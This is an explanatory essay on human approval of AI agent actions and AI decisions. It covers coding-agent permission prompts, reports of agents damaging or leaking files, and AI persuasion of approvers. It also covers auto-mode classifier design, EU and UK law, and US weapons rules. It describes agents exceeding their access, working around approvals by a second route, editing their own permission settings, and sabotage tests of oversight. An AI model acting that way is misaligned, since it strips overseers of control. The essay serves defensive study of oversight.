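The rejected plans suggest that users can be critical when they are asked something they can judge. They see a plan before the agent starts work and can compare it with what they want, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts them to ask about one technical command. The rejection rates for plans and prompts measure different things, however, since a user may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

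### How people stop being asked

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom as having no prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI also allowed every command that began with "python".

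Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic study in which new users let everything run automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to above 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5 to 9 percent.

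Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have replaced a gate with a switch. That can be sensible, because users may learn more from the direction of a whole task than from any single command. But a switch protects users only while they are watching, and only from harm they can stop in time or undo.

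In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking.) Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or flaws that might lead to harm.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems. Reports could have several causes. The model's errors contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the program around it contributed to 218.

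Closer reading would not have helped with some of these prompts, because they show the user the exact command but not its effects. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Zhong and colleagues also describe a build command that silently reads the user's secret login key because someone has planted malicious code in a component the project uses.

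The 290 reports cannot show how often review works, because people seldom publish a report about a bad command they refused. Automatic approval came up in the reports more than twice as often as uninformative prompts, but Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent prompts with little useful information drive people to allow everything.

They propose asking the user fewer questions, and asking most of them after the agent has acted. They built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, since nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer responses from the user, and agents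 succeeded as often as before. The final review protects users only if they read it, but it is one list of actual changes instead of hundreds of commands.

### When do people resist bad advice?

Long before today's AI agents existed, psychologists studying automation bias found that people in aviation and monitoring tasks overlooked problems that an automated aid had failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong. Wang and colleagues compare permission prompts to browser security warnings, which users clicked through more than 90 percent of the time.

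Rejecting a correct machine output can be just as serious as approving a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

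The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Many approval screens also make refusing harder than accepting, because accepting takes one click while refusing means finding another way to do the work.

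In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a simulated military task. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age, had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

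In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 percent of the time and cadets 3.9 percent. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it in about 18 percent of rounds and the cadets in about 8 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

The cadets had received military training and some teaching about AI, which may explain why they did better. They were also better at the task itself, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The researchers told participants whether their adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the tested adviser, while the public made almost no distinction.

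The comparison cannot prove that training made the difference. People became much more familiar with AI between 2022 and 2025, and those who choose a military academy may differ from their peers in other ways. Practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, and a short online exercise is very different from combat.

Training did not seem to make cadets more willing to accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues classify about 45 percent of rounds in both groups as rejections of correct advice. That figure probably overstates people's distrust of the AI, because it seems to count people who already had the right answer and kept it. The analysis covers about as many rounds as one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice.

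Reviewers seem to do better when the task is part of their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by working fast, and gave them tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies without such evidence, experts did tasks that matched their own work. Studies of this kind that did find bias had much weaker evidence.

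By this reasoning, Anthropic's testers probably did worse than developers protecting their own projects would. But expertise does not help much when a prompt obscures important information, or when the reviewer has already answered many prompts that day.

### What an effective reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system.

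| Condition | What the person needs | How an approval can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change the outcome | Nobody acts on a refusal |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognize the risk and know what to do about it | The prompt shows a command but not its effects |
| Self-control | The ability to pay attention, decide and follow through | The reviewer is exhausted, or the work is too dull to hold anyone's attention |
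| Fitting intentions | A real intention to reduce risk | The reviewer wants the task finished and would rather not delay it |

A binding authorization guarantees only the first condition. All 1,053 of Anthropic's testers could refuse, but most did not. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a refusal that would change nothing, such as pressing a stop button that does not work.

The conditions also affect one another. A reviewer with only a few seconds may not have time to understand a request, and may also lose the chance to refuse it. When a system is nearly always right, people have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere, which can become a habit of carelessness. In the earlier illustration, where one request in a thousand was harmful, a reviewer who handled 30 an hour would see a harmful one about every 33 hours, or roughly once in a working week.

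Reviewers who expect to justify a decision may examine it more closely. But if only refusals require a written report, a reviewer may approve a doubtful request to avoid writing one. Many users of coding agents also have a conflict of interest, because they want the result and must judge whether the steps toward it are safe.

Sterz and colleagues suggest training reviewers on examples of the system's errors and letting them form their own view before they see its answer. People who see the answer first tend to focus on whatever supports it. Participants in Kahn and colleagues' study committed to an answer before seeing the system's, which may have reduced automation bias in both groups. With a permission prompt, the user usually sees the action the agent has chosen before forming a view.

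*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up the four conditions and argues that people are more likely to have fitting intentions when their work is satisfying and they feel their contribution is meaningful. People who click "approve" several hundred times a day are unlikely to feel that way about their work.

### Who gets the blame?

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A person who could not change the outcome, lacked the relevant facts or was not in control of their actions is not responsible for what happened, even if their name is on the approval.

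People who approve AI decisions may take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the person nearest a failure in an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

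A ratification can make a person look responsible for a decision they did not control. If an agent will delete a database on schedule whatever the administrator clicks, the log may still show that the administrator approved the deletion. Somebody investigating the loss would find the administrator's name and the time of the approval, but might not find out that a refusal would have changed nothing.

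People who approve a decision without a meaningful choice may feel less responsible for the outcome. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had done less to cause the crash than those who had one. An organization that relies on such people to be vigilant because they feel responsible may get neither vigilance nor a fair account of who was at fault.

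Elish's point does not excuse every approver. The dangerous command was on the screen, and Anthropic's testers could have refused it. In a real workplace, though, whoever decided that one person should answer a hundred prompts an hour would be partly responsible for a careless approval.

### When the agent argues for approval

An agent that asks for permission can also explain why the action is necessary and answer the approver's doubts. AI systems are now very good at this kind of conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

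In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

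The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims barely correlated with participants' sense that the other side had made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

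In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Some of these findings give an approver reason to worry. The volume of an agent's long justification may be persuasive, and the approver may not spot the false parts. The AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but that is little help to an approver because an approved deletion takes effect at once.

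The results do not show how many harmful requests an AI could get past a reviewer. The participants were volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes about political questions on which reasonable people disagree. An approver decides on a specific action and can often check the facts, such as whether a backup exists. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a coding agent is usually told to finish a task. Participants had at most £1 at stake, and people may be harder to persuade when they could lose their job over a mistake.

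An approver can make a mistake even when the persuader is no better than a human. Human colleagues also argue for their requests, and the debaters in the study changed many minds. Limiting an agent's messages to human length might remove its advantage over a person, but the AI with this limit was still about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater.

A stronger measure is to withhold the AI's argument from whoever makes the decision. Anthropic does this in auto mode, where a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot "talk the classifier into making a bad call". When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

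Leaving information out makes some actions harder for the classifier to judge. If the agent proposes to cancel a job, for example, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the agent's actions. It missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for, because it no longer had their instructions.

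The same approach could work for people. An approver could see the action and the original instruction on a trusted display, and make a provisional decision before reading the agent's argument for the action. Hiding the agent's comment helped the trusting approver in Kodathala and colleagues' simulation, though the benefit for real people could be much smaller.

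## What do laws and military rules require of the human?

A software company can mostly decide for itself whether its approvers read an agent's arguments. For other uses of AI, such as hiring, face recognition and weapons, governments have written rules about the human's role. Nearly all of these rules require a competent person who can exercise judgment, but few require that person's agreement before the action goes ahead.

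### The EU requires a way to stop the system

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or form part of a medical device. The text of its oversight rule is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online guide to the Act. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

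- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt

The last two abilities mean that a person's refusal must take effect, but nothing in the list requires the system to wait for a person's decision before it acts. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 requires a switch but not a gate. Suppose a hiring program rejects 5,000 applicants overnight, and a recruiter can reverse any of the rejections in the morning. The recruiter has the override power that Article 14 requires, but if the recruiter is ill that day, all 5,000 rejections stand.

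The organization that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time to do the job, but the article doesn't limit how many decisions one person may have to review in an hour.

Article 14 also lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Stopping the system will usually require a technical measure, but a written procedure may be enough for much of the other oversight.

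These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the Act's listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
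| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private employer could therefore install a hiring system in November 2027 and keep it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as nobody significantly changes the design.

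### Two people must confirm a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people from a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is one of the few provisions in the Act that pass the refusal-or-silence test, because the deployer must not act if either person refuses or does nothing.

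The Act requires the organization to have two people confirm each match, but it does not require the machine to enforce this. It permits a provider to hide each match from security guards until two people have confirmed it, so that guards have nothing to act on before then. A deployer could also show every match immediately and rely on a rule that guards must wait.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology. A mistaken match can lead them to arrest or turn away the wrong person. Whether they need two confirmations will depend on the country.

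The two people also need not be very independent. According to the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may belong to the same organization, and one may be the person operating the system. An operator who asks a colleague "this is him, isn't it?" primes the colleague instead of getting a separate check, as the Sydney nurses did. Even if the two do not talk, they may be looking at the same blurred image.

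Confirmation by two ordinary employees may add little protection if both are bad at comparing faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on software that screens passport applications for fraud. The software listed similar faces, and participants had to decide whether the applicant was among them. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better. The Act's requirement for competence and training may therefore protect people more than its requirement for two confirmations.

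### Police may sometimes start before they ask

The Act treats the decision to use face recognition separately from the decision to act on a match. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live remote identification in public places, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, responding to imminent threats to life or threats of terrorism, and finding suspects in serious crimes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these exceptions as narrow.

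Even then, the police need a court or an independent authority to authorize each use, and the European Commission's *Recital 35* specifies that this authority's decision must be binding. In principle the authorization comes first, but in an urgent case police may start immediately and request it within 24 hours.

The rule for searching recorded footage for a suspect is looser. From December 2027, police will have to request authorization beforehand or within 48 hours, and Article 26 allows the later request even when there is no emergency. They need no authorization to first identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. If the authority refuses a request, police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

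A 48-hour delay lets a search run for up to two days before it needs authorization. A refusal can then stop the search, but deleting the data does not fully reverse it, since officers may remember a name they have seen. The case for the delay is clearest when a child has been abducted and no judge is available, but that case supports the urgent exception for live identification better than it supports a general allowance for recorded footage.

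### When a person's signature does not count

European data protection law has dealt with nominal human involvement for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organization may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. But these safeguards come after the decision, and if the person does not ask for them, the decision stands.

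Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision, so the word "solely" gives organizations a reason to put an employee at the end of the process. European data protection authorities anticipated this and warned in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that an organization cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

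The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the score to lenders. A rejected loan applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline but kept the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court handling the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

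In C-634/21, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's decision counted, the applicant might get no explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would lack the information to do so.

The Court considered what had determined the refusal rather than just which employee had signed it. No other European ruling on AI comes as close to distinguishing binding authorization from ratification. However, the Court did not quantify "strongly", and a high rate of agreement does not prove that a reviewer is passive. A loan officer who studies every file may still agree with an accurate score nearly every time. How the officer responds when the score is wrong would be better evidence.

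Britain has since written the distinction into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

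The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, wrote in *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, published before the Act, that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Someone who routinely applies the recommendation does not count. This standard is stricter than the refusal-or-silence test, which an inattentive approver can pass. But failing the British test has milder consequences, because Britain now allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, provided that the organization informs people and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. A bank whose reviewers are a formality must offer those safeguards, but it usually doesn't have to make its system wait for a person.

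### Judgment before the weapon is launched

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

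The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that human judgment in this sense means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive therefore prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article also objects to the phrase "in the loop" because it implies constant human supervision, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. It places the accountable human decision before the weapon is deployed.

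For example, a commander might have authority to send a drone to destroy radars in a certain area for one hour. If the commander refuses or does nothing, nobody launches it. After launch, the drone can find and attack several radars without further approval. The commander's decision is therefore binding for the mission but not for each target, much like a shopping agent's open mandate.

The limits matter more because no person has to approve each attack. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. A drone that reaches the edge of its area and receives no input must therefore break off. The weapon must be designed to do this, and the directive requires rigorous testing of its hardware and software. Most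 autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent.

The military argument for letting the weapon choose individual targets is a version of the always/never dilemma. War on the Rocks points out that American forces are preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If every target needed approval, an enemy could disable the weapons by jamming their radio links. The argument is strongest for targets such as radars and incoming missiles, which are relatively easy to recognize. It is weaker where a target may be a civilian, because a commander who approved the mission an hour earlier could not have known who would be there.

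The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that picks targets for people to approve, even if an officer accepts a suggestion every few seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees a gap, since people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but favours updating the existing definitions.

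The directive's 2023 wording may change or may already have been replaced. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A switch for intervening would meet that definition even if nobody had to approve the system's action first. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A developer could hardly hold an enabling code under that policy, so any binding approver would have to be inside the government.

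Several senators want a firmer basis for requiring human judgment than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced by Senator Mark Kelly, has a similar purpose. A statute would be harder to abandon than a directive, but if it keeps the word "appropriate", it will not specify which decisions require human authorization.

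The military may also fail to follow its own rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog. Officials told the watchdog that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The US defence authorization act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use. If a launch requires positive action, it will not go ahead when people do nothing. But the provision specifies no device to enforce this and no penalty for ignoring it, and it leaves the President's sole authority unchanged.

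International pledges differ in what they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That includes the warnings and advice that reach a leader. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could control that decision and still base it on an AI system's assessment of whether an attack was under way, with only minutes to question it. Neither pledge sets up inspections, so no country can use them to check what another's command system does.

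The United States seems to have lifted an explicit ban on agencies using AI to remove the human from steps critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. The ban was in a framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which probably includes the framework. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex that might. The policy in the 2025 act remains, because a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute.

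### The UN begins drafting rules

Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to write rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion at the UN, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts now have two years to produce a text. Governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, and Russia has resisted a binding text. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

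Much will depend on whether the rules require human *judgment* or human *control*. American policy calls for judgment, which a commander can exercise in full before launch. Many other governments want control, which suggests that somebody can still intervene afterwards. A draft that the experts discussed in 2025 used both words, in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Such a text could win wide support because each side could read it its own way, but it would leave open whether a weapon must be able to receive an order to stop.

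### What does a machine have to enforce?

Most of these rules require an organization to involve a person but let it decide how. The table lists what each rule requires.

| Rule | Must the action wait for a person? | What has to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight | No, but a person must be able to override or stop the system | A means of stopping the system; procedure can cover much of the rest |
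| AI Act, acting on a face match | Yes, for two people, unless the exception applies | Software or the deployer's procedure |
| AI Act, police searches of recorded footage | Not for the first 48 hours | A court or administrative authority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception allows a solely automated decision | The organization's procedure |
| British law | Usually not | The organization's procedure |
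| Directive 3000.09 | Before the mission, but not for each target | Procedure before launch; the weapon's design for limits of time and area |
| US nuclear policy | Yes | Not specified |

European payment law is stricter than any of them about the mechanism, since a bank must reject a payment if its code does not match the amount and payee. Lawmakers could be that precise because nearly every payment has an amount and a payee. A law that covers hiring tools, medical devices and cameras cannot easily prescribe one mechanism, and a detailed technical rule might soon be out of date. Leaving the mechanism open makes compliance harder to check, because an inspector can test whether software blocks an unapproved action much more easily than whether guards really wait for a second opinion.

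### Do oversight duties make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks many of these duties do harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares what 41 policies from around the world expect of people with research on what people can do. The evidence suggested that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies assign to them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and don't reliably correct its errors.

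Green's more serious charge is that the oversight policies legitimize faulty systems. Suppose a city wants to use an algorithm that wrongly flags many families for welfare fraud. Officials might hesitate to let it cut off payments by itself. If a caseworker must confirm each case, the system looks safe enough to adopt, even though the caseworker may catch few of its mistakes. The city can then blame the caseworker when a family wrongly loses its income.

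Green would move the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it doesn't rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, data quality and risk management. On paper, then, a provider cannot excuse a faulty system by adding a person. Green's charge applies better to Article 22 of the GDPR, because adding a person can exempt a decision from that article. The SCHUFA ruling makes this exemption harder to get, but it helps only people who know enough about the process to challenge it.

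In another reply, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion. Laux also finds that human overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and proposes building oversight on the assumption that they will sometimes fail. For example, several people could decide together, serve limited terms and have to justify their decisions. Banks and armies treat keyholders in a similar way. These measures would not help much in Green's welfare case if every caseworker saw the same misleading score.

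People also have reasons other than accuracy to want a human decision. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can respond. Green's evidence about error rates does not refute that reason, but it means an agency should not present the conversation as a safety check.

Measuring how well oversight works in each system could settle much of the dispute. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to assess compliance with Article 14. At one end, an inspector uses a checklist to check, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether staff have been trained. At the other, researchers run experiments on whether the overseers reduce the risk, which costs far more. Anthropic's testers would have done well on a checklist, since they all had a working way to refuse, but the experiment showed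 that few used it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't specify what share of errors they have to catch.

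## What should a binding human authorization satisfy?

To check whether oversight works, an auditor needs more specific questions than the AI Act provides. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers some for hiring software, such as whether overseers can correct a ranking outside a few predefined cases, and how the system logs a reversal. Those questions cover overrides but don't establish whether an action could have gone ahead without anyone's approval. The history of missile locks, bank payments and AI agents supports a longer list of questions.

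| | Criterion | What an auditor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing happens by default | What happened the last time nobody answered? |
| 2 | The executor lacks something only the approver can supply | Who or what else could supply it today? |
| 3 | Every route to the effect passes the enforcement point | How else could someone get the same result, and who last looked? |
| 4 | The approval covers one exact action and expires | If one digit changes after approval, does the action stop? |
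| 5 | The approver sees a trusted display | What produced the words the approver read, and do they state the effect? |
| 6 | Approvers are independent of the requester and of each other | Could one mistake or one threat sway all of them? |
| 7 | Approvers have time, competence and freedom to refuse | How long do they take, and what happened to the last person who refused? |
| 8 | Emergency and delegated authority is narrow, recorded and withdrawn afterwards | Who can skip the usual approval today, and when does that power end? |
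| 9 | The organization tests the check with requests that people ought to refuse | How many of the last test requests got through? |

### Making the approval necessary

In July 1945 the atomic bombing would go ahead unless Truman intervened, so his silence had the same effect as his consent. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, avoids treating silence as consent by ending a request or leaving it on hold when time runs out. Similarly, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, recommends denying an action when supervisors are unreachable or when no approval policy covers what an agent tries to do. These rules also stop sound work when nobody is available to approve it, so the organization has to pay for deputies at night and on holidays.

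Such a default does not prevent the executor from acting if it already has everything it needs. Before 1977, Minuteman crews had orders to wait, but they also had the code. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, recommends *just-in-time credentials*, which an agent receives only when it needs them for a high-impact action. If only a person's decision can release the credential, the agent cannot take the action without that decision. However, when the service that releases credentials is down, nobody can carry out even an approved action.

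An agent with a second route to the same result doesn't need that credential. Railway, for example, had put a delay on deletions made through its website but not on those made through its programming interface. Agents may also be able to edit the settings that restrict them. *PegasusAI Studio* therefore lets agents change a scientist's project files freely but makes them ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter their own permissions.

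Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends building constraints into an agent's decision logic so that it cannot bypass approvals. If that logic runs inside the agent's own program, it gives less protection than a separate service that withholds the credential needed to act. Finding every way around the approvals takes expert time, and somebody has to repeat the search whenever the agent gets a new tool.

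### Approving the right action

Kodathala and colleagues found that in some agent products, the action can change after a person approves it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that prevents this for agents that manage servers. The gateway ties each approval to one tool and its exact inputs. The approval also expires, so the agent cannot save it for later.

Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, has looser approval rules. Permission to edit files lasts for a session, and permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, although CodeBuddy may require approval again if a later command looks suspicious. This spares users many prompts. With exact approvals, even correcting a typo in an invoice number requires a new decision.

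The description of the action matters as much as the binding, as Citibank found when its warning omitted the amount. The server gateway shows approvers a preview of what would change. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, because people struggle to decipher long logs. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps, but an agent's explanation of its own request is not a trusted display. Developers have to build an accurate description for every kind of action, and software cannot predict all the effects of some actions, such as running an unfamiliar script.

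### Getting a real decision

Hospital nurses rarely checked doses independently even when policy required it, and the robbers in Belfast coerced both keyholders with one plan. Approvers should therefore decide before they hear each other's answers and, where possible, work from different evidence. A second approver adds a salary and a longer wait, and two approvers will wrongly refuse more requests than one would.

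Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even though they were free to refuse it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for better oversight. Overseers should train on cases where the system was wrong, and overriding it should not hurt their careers when their employers count how many cases they finish.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers refuse requests and how quickly they answer. Few refusals or very fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping, though the refusal rate alone is weak evidence. For high-risk actions, it also suggests requiring a written reason for approving or rejecting. Approving a doubtful request then takes as much effort as rejecting it. This slows reviewers down, so the organization must hire more of them or send them fewer requests.

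### Exceptions and tests

Sometimes an organization needs a person to act when the usual approvers cannot. Eisenhower's advance instructions were risky partly because the commanders who used them also judged whether the conditions were met. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's authority to a period or session, recording who delegated it, and never giving the agent more power than that person has. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends expiry timers for delegations. But an emergency may outlast the timer or fall outside the conditions.

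An untested check may fail because the mechanism lets an unapproved action through or because people approve a bad one. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment, which tests the mechanism. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a broader experiment in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a controlled copy of the workplace, then report the share of attempts that oversight catches. It rates the experiment's feasibility as low to moderate because the copy must resemble the real workplace and log everything. A good result wouldn't prove that oversight works as well on an ordinary day.

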